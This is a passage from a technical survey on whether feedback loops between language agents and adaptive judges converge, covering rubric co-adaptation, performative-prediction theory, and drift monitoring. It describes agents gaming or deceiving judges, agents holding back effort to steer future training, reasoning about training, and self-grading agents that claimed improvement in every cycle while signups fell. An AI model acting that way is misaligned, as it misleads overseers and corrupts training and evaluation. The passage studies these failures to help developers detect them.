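Adapting the judge does not reliably help. In the RACE comparison, static rubrics written by GPT-4.1 led to an average of 71.0, just behind EvoLM but ahead of two other methods that adapt the judge, at 70.8 and 68.6. In Ding and colleagues' tests, a method that used a stronger outside model to revise the rubrics during training scored 5.9 on HealthBench with the smaller agent, far below static rubrics.

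Timing seems to account for much of RACE's advantage. When the experimenters kept its other parts but switched phases on a fixed schedule, the average fell to 71.3, and with random phase lengths it fell to 71.4. The agent's phases lasted 27 steps on average in the first half of training and 21 in the second, which suggests that each new rubric was useful for a shorter time. RACE adjusts its triggers to keep phases near 25 steps, which partly determines these lengths, but there is no sign in them that the rubrics were approaching a final version. On about a quarter of prompts, every answer continued to receive the same score, but that share did not climb as it had under the fixed schedule.

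The gains in the RACE comparison deserve more trust than those on HealthBench. Most of the RACE benchmarks, such as school mathematics and program writing, have right or wrong answers, so an agent can't score well on them just by learning what its training judge rewards. Ding and colleagues used the same judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for training and evaluation, so some of the improvement on HealthBench could come from learning what that model scores highly. They also ran each experiment only once. A version whose rubric generator never learned still beat the prepared rubrics, though it did worse than the full method, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on adaptation.

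### Converging on gaming that is harder to see

Wang and colleagues objected that co-adaptation may lead an agent and its judge to share blind spots instead of removing them. A judge that learns to catch one trick pushes the agent to find another, and the tricks that survive are the ones the judge can't detect. Scores would then stabilize and the rubrics would look demanding, but the work would not improve. Ding and colleagues say this could happen with their own method, especially because the agent and the rubric writer are built on the same base model.

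The incentives in these systems allow this because they reward a rubric for spreading the scores, even if it doesn't spread them by quality. A criterion that half the answers meet gets the same credit whether it separates good diagnoses from bad ones or long answers from short ones.

RACE has a similar weakness in how it trains new rubrics. Each stored pair has a "better" and a "worse" answer according to the old rubric, and a new rubric earns reward for widening the gap in that direction and loses reward for reversing the order. Suppose the old rubric gave two answers 0.70 and 0.72, and the first was actually better. A new rubric that gives them 0.5 and 0.9 gets the maximum reward for turning a slight error into a large one. If all the scores were tied, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, so the new rubric learns an arbitrary preference. In Wei and colleagues'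 model, a preference like that is enough to start a takeover. Whether this happens in RACE is unknown, but the benchmark gains suggest that such errors did not dominate.

Ding and colleagues ran the most direct test of what happens without an anchor. They removed the prepared rubrics and rewarded each new rubric when revising an answer to satisfy it raised the answer's score on that same rubric. A rubric could earn this reward by asking for something easy to add. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter agent:

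| Test | Before training | Prepared rubrics only | Evolving, anchored | Evolving, no anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, hard medical questions | 12.6 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 18.9 |
| RaR-Medicine, other medical questions | 15.1 | 11.4 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| MT-Bench, second turn of a conversation | 6.8 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| FollowBench, all instructions met | 47.8 | 32.5 | 53.9 | 34.5 |

The agent without an anchor improved almost as much as the anchored one on the kind of question it trained on, but on everything else, including medical questions from another source, it ended up worse than before training. The unanchored rubric writer's rubrics also picked the preferred answer more often on safety questions, rising from 29% to 54%, but less often on instruction following, falling from 54% to 45%.

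This pattern fits the objection, but it doesn't show that co-adaptation is the cause. Agents trained only on the prepared rubrics, which never changed, lost about as much on the other tests. So a narrow judge can cause these losses whether or not it adapts. In this experiment, an adapting judge avoided them only when part of its own reward came from outside the loop.

RACE and EvoRubrics are anchored, but they rewrite only the criteria and leave the model that decides whether an answer meets them frozen. If an agent learned to deceive that model, as the Llama agent did in Liu and colleagues' experiment, a sharper criterion would help only if the frozen model could still apply it correctly. The refitted reward models in the iterated RLHF study could learn from deceptive answers, but only because a labeller outside the loop marked them as bad.

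## Which assumptions fail for language agents

The original convergence theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and data that change smoothly with the current model and depend on nothing else. Language agents violate all of these conditions. Researchers have replaced several of them, but most of the replacements add requirements that a language agent meets only when feedback is very weak, if at all.

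### Networks are not convex in their weights

Reordering the hidden units of a neural network changes its weights but not its outputs, so many different sets of weights fit the data equally well. Averaging two of the best-fitting sets usually gives a worse network. A strongly convex loss has only one lowest point, so a network's loss can't be strongly convex in its weights.

Mofakhami and colleagues get around this by requiring strong convexity only in the predictions, so that copies with the same outputs count as one model. They prove that a round of retraining multiplies the root-mean-square difference between two models' predictions by at most

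√(Cε)·M/γ

where γ is the curvature of the loss in the prediction, M is its largest gradient, and ε and C describe how the data respond. If this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction.

The conditions on the data are stricter than before. Here ε limits the χ² divergence, which is the sum over all outcomes of (new probability − old probability)² / old probability. Suppose a small change to a judge makes agents go from writing some trick answer once in a million outputs to once in a hundred. Only 1% of the probability has moved, but this answer alone adds about 100 to the divergence. If the two judges' scores typically differ by 0.1, ε must be at least 10,000, and the factor is at least 100 even when M and γ are both 1.

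The divergence is infinite if the old agents could never have written the answer. Wahi notes that a language model gives every allowed text some probability unless the decoding rules exclude it, but many systems exclude unlikely tokens.

The constant C limits how much rarer deployment can make any part of the original data. If some kind of answer falls from 10% of outputs to 0.1%, and two judges could disagree only about answers of that kind, C is at least 100. C is far larger if the loop converges on one kind of answer.

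Mofakhami and colleagues show that a small shift in the data under the earth mover's distance, a more lenient measure, doesn't guarantee convergence. In their counterexample, a model predicts (k/ε)·x, with k between 1 and 3, and deploying it puts all the data at x = εk. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75, so the next k is 3.75 divided by the current one. If k starts at 1.5, it alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever. This happens for every ε, even though the data move by only ε each round. The old and new data don't overlap, so their χ² divergence is infinite.

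Full convergence also requires that averaging the predictions of two available models always gives another available model. Networks of a fixed size generally don't have this property. For them, the paper proves a weaker result under squared error, in which the factor doubles and retraining reaches only a neighbourhood of the stable predictor. How close it gets depends on how well the networks can approximate the ideal predictor.

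The paper's main example is a moderation system in which a classifier gives each post a score f between 0 and 1 − δ. The system rejects the post with probability f + δ, and a rejected author submits a fresh draw from the original pool. The factor for networks is then 2(1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 only if δ is above two thirds. For the factor to be below 1, the system must therefore reject even the lowest-scoring posts more than two thirds of the time, so the classifier has little influence.

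The neighbourhood can also be too large to be informative. If δ = 0.7 and the networks can match the ideal predictor to within 0.01, the theorem puts the limit within about 0.45 of the stable predictor, but all predictions already lie between 0 and 0.3. For δ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.05, which is half the range of predictions.

The paper's simulations did better than this. They applied the same rejection rule to credit-scoring data, and rejected applicants redrew only the features they could change. Small two-layer networks converged at both δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9. The main experiments used six hidden units, or about 80 parameters, and networks with up to 32 hidden units also converged.

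These results apply to a reward model that learns bounded scores by squared error, provided each refit finds the best available network, but not to language models trained with the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. The gradient of this loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The loss is also flat in directions that change only how the model divides the remaining probability among other tokens.

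### Prompts change in jumps

Sensitivity compares how much a model changes with how much its data change. Counting edited words is a poor way to measure how much a prompt has changed, because deleting "not" from "do not run the tests" edits only one word but reverses the instruction. Wahi points out that a long addition may have little effect, and that limiting a prompt's length does not usefully bound how much behaviour can change. A KL penalty does, because it applies to the outputs themselves.

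Convexity has no direct meaning for prompts, since no prompt lies halfway between two others. For the same reason, developers can't damp a loop by moving a tenth of the way to a new prompt.

Prompt optimizers often keep only the best-scoring candidate, which adds another kind of jump. Suppose one prompt produces long answers and another produces short ones, and a judge with weight w on thoroughness gives them average scores of w and 1 − w. Refitting the judge on long answers lowers w to 0.4 because labellers dislike the padding, and refitting it on short answers raises w to 0.6 because they complain about missing details. The optimizer then switches prompts every round, and the loop has no stable point.

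Choosing the prompt at random can restore one. Let the optimizer use the long-answer prompt with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2w − 1)/T))

where a higher T makes the choice less sensitive to the scores. If the refitted weight depends on the mix of answers in proportion, it is 0.6 − 0.2P, and w = ½ is stable. A change in w changes the next w by at most 0.1/T times as much, so the loop converges for any T above 0.1. With T = 0.2 and a start at 0.6, the next values are 0.454, 0.523 and 0.489.

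This works because the loop now adjusts a probability instead of the prompt, and a probability can change by small amounts. Liu's experiment with eleven weighted prompt prefixes has the same structure. An optimizer that keeps writing new prompts lacks this structure, because each new prompt can introduce behaviour that no mixture of the old prompts produced.

### Agents remember earlier judges

A distribution map requires that the same judge always lead to the same data. This may not hold for an agent with stored notes, examples or a conversation history, because it might still act partly on habits it learned under an earlier judge.

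Some kinds of memory help a loop settle. Farina and Perdomo describe a model by Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj in which the data move only part of the way toward D(θ) each round:

Dₜ = (1 − α)·Dₜ₋₁ + α·D(θₜ)

In the thoroughness loop, full retraining on such data has the same effect as a partial update with η = α. This kind of memory can therefore stop a loop from overshooting but not from running away.

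Other kinds of memory can destabilise a loop that looks safe. Suppose agents' notes record whether the judge has been getting stricter, and agents add 1.2 extra checks for every unit by which its expectation rose last round. They then deliver

1 + 0.5θₜ + 1.2(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

If the judge never changed, the last term would be zero and the feedback strength would be 0.5. But when developers refit the judge every round, starting from 0, the expected level goes to 1, 2.7, 4.4, 5.2, 4.6, 2.6 and then below zero, swinging more and more widely around the stable point at 2. A developer who measured ρ by holding each judge fixed until the agents settled would wrongly conclude that the loop converges.

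*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose environment depends on both the current policy and the previous environment. It assumes the environment would settle if the policy stayed the same. One way to reduce the old environment's influence is to keep each policy in use for several rounds and retrain only on data from the last round. If that influence halves every round, ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold, but if it falls by only 10% per round, the same reduction takes 66 rounds.

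Waiting this way wastes data from the earlier rounds. Rank and colleagues therefore propose a mixed method that uses data from all rounds since the last update, with more samples from the recent ones. They tested it in a simulated grid world where one agent proposed moves and a second, slowly adapting agent could override them. Over 20 trials, the mixed method settled faster than waiting alone or retraining every round.

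Waiting doesn't help if the memory never fades. A rule that an optimizer writes into a shared prompt affects every later task until someone removes it. Wahi notes that developers can at least roll such text back to an earlier version. Resetting the text to the same version before every training run would remove this source of memory, but it would also discard any useful lessons the text contained.

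Farina and Perdomo's no-regret result extends to data that depend on the whole history of models. But in this setting it guarantees only a stable sequence, meaning that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually appeared. Developers can't deploy a stable sequence again as they could a stable mixture, because drawing the old models at random could change their order and produce different data.

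### Agents act over many steps

An agent that repairs a program takes many steps, and each step affects what it sees next. Reinforcement learning describes such a task with a set of states, the actions available in each, and rules for the reward and the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ (unrelated to the curvature γ) makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, the agent in effect looks about ten steps ahead.

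*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both the reward rule and the next-state rule depend on the policy in use. For a language agent, the reward rule could include a judge that adapts to the agent, and the next-state rule could include users who adapt to it. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment that results from using it.

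Their smallest example has one state and two actions. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Action a might be asking a clarifying question, which lowers the immediate reward but teaches users to write clearer requests. Whenever θ is above zero, b has the higher reward, so retraining drops a. The stable policy never asks and averages ½ per step, while a policy that asks a quarter of the time averages ½ + ε/8.

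Without a penalty, a tiny change in rewards can switch the best policy from one action to another. To smooth these jumps, Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure d, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. They then subtract (λ/2)‖d‖² from the total reward, which favours policies that spread their visits evenly. This penalty does the job of strong convexity. They prove that retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised problem if

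λ > 12·|S|^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5|S|ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where |S| is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the reward and next-state rules to d.

With ten states and γ = 0.9, the factor |S|^(5/2)/(1 − γ)⁴ is about 3.2 million. Once the constants are included, λ must exceed about 190 million times ε_p plus 7.6 million times ε_r. Even if ε_p is only one in a million and ε_r is zero, λ must be above 190. With two actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward is then at most 10, while the penalty is at least 475, so the agent would be trained mostly to spread its visits evenly.

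The condition becomes much harder to meet for realistic tasks. Increasing the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the required λ by 10,000. A language agent's state also includes the text in its context, and even ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ different texts.

Mandal and colleagues also prove convergence for single gradient steps, which are closer to how developers train language models. In the ten-state example, that result requires ε_p to be below about one in seven million, however large λ is. If developers have only samples, the current policy must also visit the situations that the next policy will depend on.

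In practice, much smaller penalties can be enough. In a grid world where other agents could override the learner's moves, retraining with a penalty of λ = 1 converged when those agents responded smoothly to the learner's policy, but not when they responded very sharply. Even with smooth responses, retraining did not converge if λ was too small.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) assumes that rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in D known features of each state and action, which lets D replace the number of states in the bound. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the new bound on λ improves on the earlier one by a factor of about |S|^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³, or 32,000 in the ten-state example. However, the sensitivity of the next-state rule must now also stay below a limit that increasing λ cannot raise. With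 two actions per state and the values used in the paper's comparison, that limit is about 0.00009.

The theorem also assumes that policies with different occupancy measures have different average features, which makes the number of states matter again. A policy for |S| states with A actions each involves |S|(A − 1) independent choices, and the averages of D features can't distinguish all such policies unless D is at least that large. If the agent can reach every state, the number of features must therefore grow with the number of states. Mandal and Radanović note that without this assumption about average features, retraining may converge to a different policy with the same averages.

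### Reaching the optimal policy

All of these methods aim for a stable policy, which may be worse than the optimal one. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first method that provably reaches an optimal policy in a polynomial number of evaluations. The objective includes a bonus for keeping the policy random, with weight λ. Each round has four steps:

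1. Change the current policy slightly in a random direction, and also in the opposite direction.
2. Deploy both versions and measure how well each does in the environment it brings about.
3. Repeat this for many directions, and use the differences to estimate which changes to the policy would help most.
4. Move a small part of the way toward the policy that this estimate favours.

The estimate includes the policy's influence on its environment, which retraining does not account for, because each version faces its own environment. In the clarifying-question example, the method could detect that asking more often improves later requests.

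A flat point of the objective need not be its maximum, as the earlier example with performative risk −0.25θ² showed. Chen and Huang prove that every flat point is optimal if the bonus is strong enough relative to the environment's response, the response is smooth, and every policy visits every state for at least a fixed minimum share of the time. With ten states, this minimum share is at most 10%. Even at 10%, with two actions per state and γ = 0.9, no value of λ meets the condition on the bonus unless ε_p is below about 0.000002. For language agents, the minimum share would be practically zero.

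The number of evaluations also rises quickly with the precision required. To come within κ of the optimum, the method needs on the order of 1/κ⁴ evaluations, which is 10,000 for κ = 0.1 and 100 million for κ = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. In each evaluation, the environment has to react to a new policy. The method outperformed repeated retraining in a simulation, where the environment reacts at once, but users and refitted judges take time to react.

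### Agents may anticipate training

In the basic theory, the data depend on the model in use, but nobody produces data to influence the next model. A language agent may do so if it can reason about its own training.

OpenAI observed that by the end of reinforcement learning, models reasoned elaborately about evaluation and training in some scenarios, which made it hard for researchers to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model may also recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* cites evidence that models sometimes base their behaviour on how it will affect later checkpoints, which some models describe as future versions of themselves. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, October 2026) reports that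 the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models.

The thoroughness loop shows how such reasoning could change where a loop settles. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, agents that ignore the future deliver 1 + 0.5θ checks, and the judge's expectation settles at 2. Suppose instead that agents try to make the next judge less demanding. The refitted judge will expect whatever they deliver, so they deliver half a check less for any given θ. The loop converges just as fast, but to 1 instead of 2. Once it settles, the judge predicts the agents' behaviour perfectly, so its prediction errors can't show that the agents are holding back.

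How far developers move the judge toward each refit affects where this loop settles only if the agents anticipate training. If developers move it only halfway, holding back has half as much effect on the next judge. If what the agents lose by holding back grows with the square of the amount, they then hold back only a quarter of a check, and the loop settles at 1.5.

The theorem can still apply if agents anticipate the same way every round, because their outputs then depend only on the current judge. It doesn't apply if the amount they hold back depends on what they have learned about earlier updates. If an agent behaves differently when it thinks it is in training, convergence in training doesn't show how it will behave after release.

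### How far the no-regret result helps

Farina and Perdomo's no-regret result allows jumps, memory and even agents that deliberately mislead the judge, because it assumes nothing about how the data respond. But it requires a learner with a regret bound, and the bounds they use cover convex losses. No regret bound is known for open-ended prompt search or for reinforcement learning of large language models, so the result gives no guarantee when the learner is the language agent itself.

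The guarantee can still cover a simpler learner that controls part of the agent, such as one that chooses among ten fixed prompts with adjustable probabilities. Its expected loss is linear in those probabilities, and therefore convex. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and developers can score all ten prompts on every task, then by Farina and Perdomo's bound for gradient descent, the resulting mixture is within 0.05 of stability after about 18,000 rounds. No prompt on the list would then have done much better on the same data, but the guarantee does not cover prompts outside the list.

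Farina and Perdomo's result is more useful when the judge is the learner. Suppose a judge combines fixed rubric criteria using adjustable weights, and developers fit the weights to labels by squared error. This loss is convex in the weights, however complicated the agents are, because the agents' training affects only the data. The result then guarantees a stable mixture of judges, or a stable sequence if the agents have memory. It doesn't apply when developers train all the layers of a neural network as the reward model.

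Even with a qualifying judge, stability means only that no other choice of weights would have predicted the labels noticeably better on average. So a loop can be stable even when its agents hold back effort or learn to fool the labellers.

| Assumption | How language agents break it | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex loss | Neural networks are not convex in their weights | Mofakhami and colleagues: networks trained by squared error approach a neighbourhood of the stable predictor, if feedback is weak and old and new data overlap enough |
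| Smooth response | Small prompt edits can have large effects, and keeping only the winning prompt creates jumps | Random choice from a fixed list can restore a stable point; Farina and Perdomo: stable mixtures for learners with a regret bound |
| No memory | Notes and histories carry over the influence of earlier judges | Rank and colleagues: convergence if the environment settles under a fixed policy; Farina and Perdomo: stable sequences for learners with a regret bound |
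| One-step prediction | Each action affects what the agent sees next | Mandal and colleagues and Mandal and Radanović: convergence to a stable policy with a strong enough penalty; Chen and Huang: an optimal policy under stricter conditions |
| Passive response | Agents may choose answers for their effect on later training | The original theorem, if agents anticipate in the same way every round; Farina and Perdomo: stable mixtures or sequences of judges with a regret bound |

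## Measuring whether a loop has settled

Few of the convergence guarantees cover language agents, so developers usually have to judge from a loop's own records whether it has settled. If the latest change is small, the loop may have settled, or it may still have far to move, slowly. Knowing the feedback strength helps developers tell which.

### Feedback strength from three models

Hardt shows that three successive models can be enough to estimate the stable point. In the one-number loop, each change is b times the one before. If the judge's expected number of checks goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5, the changes are 1 and 0.5, so b is 0.5. The developer can then calculate that a = 1 and that the stable point is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 before the loop reaches it.

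The method also works on a loop moving away from its fixed point. For example, the values 0, 1 and 2.2 give b = 1.2 and a fixed point of −5. Unlike ρ, the ratio b has a sign, so it distinguishes a steady climb from overshooting.

For a model with many parameters, let Δₜ be the change from round t to round t + 1. The estimate becomes

b = (Δₜ₊₁ · Δₜ) / ‖Δₜ‖²

This formula is correct if feedback is equally strong in every direction, but it can fail badly otherwise. In the three-answer preference cycle, each small deviation from equal shares turned by a right angle and became 1.7 times as long. Changes at right angles have an inner product of zero, so the formula gives b = 0 even though the loop is spiralling outward. Comparing the lengths of the two changes would reveal the growth. To recover the feedback in all directions, a developer needs as many independent changes as there are parameters,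 plus one more round. A rubric with ten weights therefore requires at least twelve successive models, and a neural network has too many parameters for this to be feasible.

### Noise and changing tasks

Sampling error makes the ratio unreliable once the changes become small. If the third value in the example is measured 0.05 too high, the estimate is 0.55 instead of 0.5. The same error in round 6, when the true changes are 0.063 and 0.031, gives an estimate of 1.3, which would suggest that the loop is diverging.

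Averaging over many late rounds doesn't help, because the error is systematic. When a loop hovers around its stable point, a random jump away from it tends to be followed by a partial return. As rounds accumulate, the pooled ratio therefore approaches −(1 − b)/2, or −0.25 for b = 0.5, and a developer would wrongly conclude that the loop overcorrects. With enough rounds, regressing each value on the previous value, instead of each change on the previous change, avoids this bias.

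A changing environment causes a different error. Suppose b is 0.5, but the tasks get harder and a rises by 0.2 every round. Starting from 0, the judge's expectation goes to 1, 1.7, 2.25 and 2.725, and the ratios of consecutive changes are 0.7, 0.79 and 0.86. These ratios approach 1, which would normally suggest that feedback is almost strong enough to prevent convergence, but here it happens because the tasks keep getting harder. Hardt notes that in such cases the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of feedback unless the developer knows something about how the environment changes.

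### Error bars that include earlier errors

Gao and colleagues estimate feedback from the data within a round instead of using the ratio. They use each data point's "score", which measures how much more likely that point would become if the deployed model changed slightly. If the loss gradient varies systematically with the score, changing the model would shift the next refit. When a system makes random choices with known probabilities, developers can calculate the score with a formula. Otherwise, they can estimate it by deploying slightly altered versions of the model, one for each parameter, and comparing the data.

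The estimate then feeds into the error bars, which have to include the error a refit inherits from earlier rounds as well as its own. In the one-number loop, if v is the variance of the current model and s² is the variance that a single refit adds, then

v(next) = b²v + s²

An ordinary confidence interval uses only s², so in the long run its width is √(1 − b²) times what it should be. Its target is the model that retraining on unlimited data would have reached in the same round. By this formula, a nominal 95% interval would contain that target 89% of the time for b = 0.57 and 61% for b = 0.9. To cover the stable point as well, Gao and colleagues widen the region by an upper bound on the remaining distance to it.

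In a simulated loan market where interest rates strongly affected who applied (local feedback of about 0.57), ordinary intervals covered the round's target in 88.8% of 10,000 simulations, close to what the formula predicts. Corrected intervals covered it in 94.7%.

Their language-model experiment had much weaker feedback. A router chose between a fast and a slow mode of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model whose parameters stayed fixed. In slow mode, the model reasoned before answering mathematics problems and took a vote among five direct answers on commonsense questions. For each question, the router made five independent choices, an average of one by coin toss. The system drew a stored response for each choice and scored it by correctness minus a small penalty for length. The mode that produced the best response became the label for that question. The researchers then refitted the router, a logistic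 regression with five parameters, to the labels from 10,000 questions. They ran 10,000 simulations of this loop.

| Confidence region | Round | Covers the round's target | Covers the stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, after one refit | 1 | 95.25% | 84.86% |
| Ordinary variance, widened for remaining distance | 55 | 94.71% | 98.60% |
| Also corrected for inherited error | 55 | 94.74% | 98.61% |

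After one refit, the ordinary region misses the stable point too often because the router is still moving. By round 55 this problem is gone, and correcting for error inherited from earlier rounds makes almost no difference. The local feedback was only about 0.066, so less than half a percent of one round's variance carries over to the next.

The researchers waited 55 rounds because they had proven only that the feedback strength was at most 0.85. If the measured value of 0.066 held everywhere, four rounds would have been enough to meet the same standard. But 0.066 is a local estimate, and feedback may be stronger further from the stable point.

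The stable router was also far from the best one. It sent 56% of mathematics attempts to the slow mode and averaged a utility of 0.452 on them, whereas the slow mode alone averages 0.713. A penalty on large parameters probably kept the router near an even split. The confidence region accurately locates the stable point but doesn't measure how well the router performs there.

### Zeros in the strategy audit

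A loop can also look settled because its updates have stopped running. This may have happened in Liu's audit of the agent with eleven prompt strategies. The program multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.08 after a win against the baseline and by 0.96 after a loss. No weight can fall below 0.001, and the program rescales the weights to sum to 1 after every comparison.

The audit measures how far training on text tasks changes what the agent later learns on visual tasks (mostly text descriptions, not images). Let w_V be the weights after 30 rounds of visual tasks from an even start, and w_TV the weights after the same training from a start shaped by text tasks. The coupling is

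‖w_TV − w_V‖ / ‖w_V‖

It is zero only if the two sets of weights are identical. Liu reports eight conditions:

| Judge | Repetitions | Average coupling, text to visual | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May | 8 | 1.18 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with real images | 10 | 1.15 | 0% |
| DashScope, 30 rounds | 10 | 1.08 | 10% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 8 | 1.06 | 0% |
| Qwen-plus | 30 | 0.19 | 83% |
| DeepSeek, judging its own answers | 30 | 0.03 | 97% |
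| GPT-4o, June | 8 | 0.00 | 100% |
| GPT-4o, June, equal steps for wins and losses | 8 | 0.00 | 100% |

Liu blames the drop between May and June on a silent update to GPT-4o. The update could change which strategies win, but it probably could not produce exact zeros. Under the published rule, every comparison changes a weight, whichever answer wins. The choice of strategy is random, so even a judge that picked winners at random would almost always leave two runs with different weights. If the judge's verdicts never arrived, the weights would stay equal, which would explain the exact zeros in both directions in all eight repetitions.

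Another row in the table strengthens this suspicion. *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026), an earlier paper on the same experiments, reports that the Qwen-plus run stopped after 7 of 30 planned repetitions because payment for the API account was overdue. Five of the seven had nonzero coupling, and those five averaged 1.119. Dividing their total by 30 gives 0.187, which is the audit's figure, and 25 zeros out of 30 is 83%. The audit therefore seems to count repetitions that never ran as zeros. In the DeepSeek run, only the first of 30 repetitions had nonzero coupling.

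The June 27 rerun used the same dated version of GPT-4o through another access service. Coupling averaged 1.25 with the original update rule and 1.01 with equal steps, with no zeros in ten repetitions. If a model update caused the earlier collapse, either the provider reversed it soon afterwards or the two services supplied different models. A fault in the pipeline is a simpler explanation, but only a record of the judge's replies could confirm it.

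The strong results don't fit the published rule either. Under that rule, sixteen straight wins would raise a strategy's share from 9% to about 26%, but the earlier paper reports a share of 48.4% after 16 rounds. The code probably used a different rule, and some rules could concentrate the weights on one strategy and produce coupling close to zero. The audit is therefore poor evidence about how quickly judges change, though it gives experimenters a good reason to count their updates.

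### Separating a changed judge from a changed agent

Developers can test for a silent update to the judge by having it score the same material again. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) builds a monitor around a fixed set of human-labelled items, which the current judge re-scores at regular intervals while it also scores the agent's new outputs. Changes in the agent can't affect the fixed items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge has changed.

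The test works like a series of bets that the gap has moved, one for each re-scored item, starting with a stake of 1. If the judge has not changed, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches the alarm threshold of 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer looks. (The threshold is higher when the monitor follows several scores at once.) The 5% limit does not hold for an ordinary significance test that a developer repeats after every new observation. In Li's comparison, such a test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed.

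Li's monitor detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the agent. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to diagnose because it also lowered the agent's scores, which could set off the alarm for a worse agent first. When the monitor gave the fixed items up to 300 more steps to raise their own alarm, it identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs. Liu could have used the same principle to test the claim of a silent update without running the loop, by storing pairs of answers in May and asking GPT-4o to compare them again in June.

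### Steady approval without progress

An unchanged judge can still approve a loop that is going nowhere. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to increase signups. A hidden simulator counted signups from features of the page, such as its size, the length of its text, the number of steps and whether it had a clear button. The agent couldn't reach the simulator. In each of six cycles the agent proposed a change, and one of three gates decided whether to keep it:

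- Self-grading relied on the agent's own report.
- A stronger model read the files, the change and its own past verdicts, with instructions to reject by default.
- The external gate accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

| Gate | Harmful or useless changes accepted | Real improvements accepted | Peak signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
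| Stronger model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| External signal | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The site started with about 33 signups, and the figures are averages over three repetitions. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups did not rise in 56% of them.

In one self-graded run, the agent removed two unnecessary steps, rewrote the landing page and removed a verification step, which raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added social proof, an email field and a testimonial, and signups fell to 98, then 97, then 91. The loop still recorded all six changes as improvements. A constant approval rate can therefore occur whether results are improving, stagnating or declining.

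The external gate scored perfectly by definition, because it accepts exactly the changes that the simulator counts as improvements. The stronger model's results are more informative. It accepted some useless changes and rejected some useful ones. Park and Choi also ran a control task with requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as a form with an email field. On that task, the stronger model accepted no useless changes, while half of the changes that self-grading accepted were useless. This suggests that the stronger model failed on the first task because it lacked information about what affected signups, much like the blind judges in Kumar and colleagues' repair loop.

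The external signal helped mainly by controlling which changes were kept. When the agent learned only whether the gate had accepted its change, not the number of signups, the final average was still 110. These results come from a small pilot with one simulator, whose settings determine how often a plausible edit does harm. The simulator also counted signups without checking their quality, so it rewarded removing email verification, a change the stronger model had rejected because it could let in unverified users.

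Park and Choi began this work after watching a real web service run an agent loop for six weeks. The loop accepted all 57 of the cycles it evaluated, while signups, payments and other outside measures stayed at zero or flat.

### Why human reference labels age

Where no external measure exists, developers usually check a judge against human labels. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that a fixed set of labels loses its value for this purpose as systems adapt to the judge. The argument concerns search and question-answering systems, and it runs as follows:

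1. Researchers find that a judge agrees with people about the outputs of existing systems.
2. Developers then build similar judges into new systems, for example to rank documents or filter training data. People often do prefer the results, so the gains are real at first.
3. The new systems now produce what the judge recognises as good. Their scores partly reflect access to the judge's preferences, and the old agreement figure does not apply to them.

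Suppose a judge wrongly approves every answer of one kind and misjudges 5% of the rest. If that kind makes up 1% of the old outputs, the judge's error rate on them is about 6%. If agents learn to give such answers 40% of the time, its error rate on current outputs is 43%, but a developer who re-scores the old outputs will still get 6%. Labeling about 200 current outputs by hand would be enough to estimate the new rate to within seven percentage points.

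Dietz calls for fresh human assessment of current systems in every evaluation cycle. Hidden labels, varied prompts and panels of judges offer less protection, because developers can build the same methods into their systems. Dietz's position paper reports no new experiment, but the training runs by Liu, Yu and colleagues fit its argument. In those runs, a judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary outputs poorly predicted what happened once agents had trained against that judge.

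Li's method relies on fixed labels. Because the agent can't affect a fixed set, a developer can use it to check whether the judge has changed. For the same reason, the developer can't use it to check whether the judge is still right about what the agent now produces, and so also needs labels on the agent's current outputs.

### What to log

Many of the mistakes above would have been easy to catch with better records. Averages are not enough, since Liu's May batch kept no weights and nobody can now check how they moved. For a loop between an agent and a judge, the following records would cover the main ways of wrongly concluding that it has settled:

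| Record in every round | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the agent, judge and prompts, and the service that supplied them | Changes that nobody intended |
| Judge calls attempted, verdicts received and updates applied | A loop that is still because it has failed |
| The full parameters or strategy weights, with the size and direction of each change | Slow convergence, overshooting and rotation |
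| Sample size and estimated error of each refit | Movement that is only noise |
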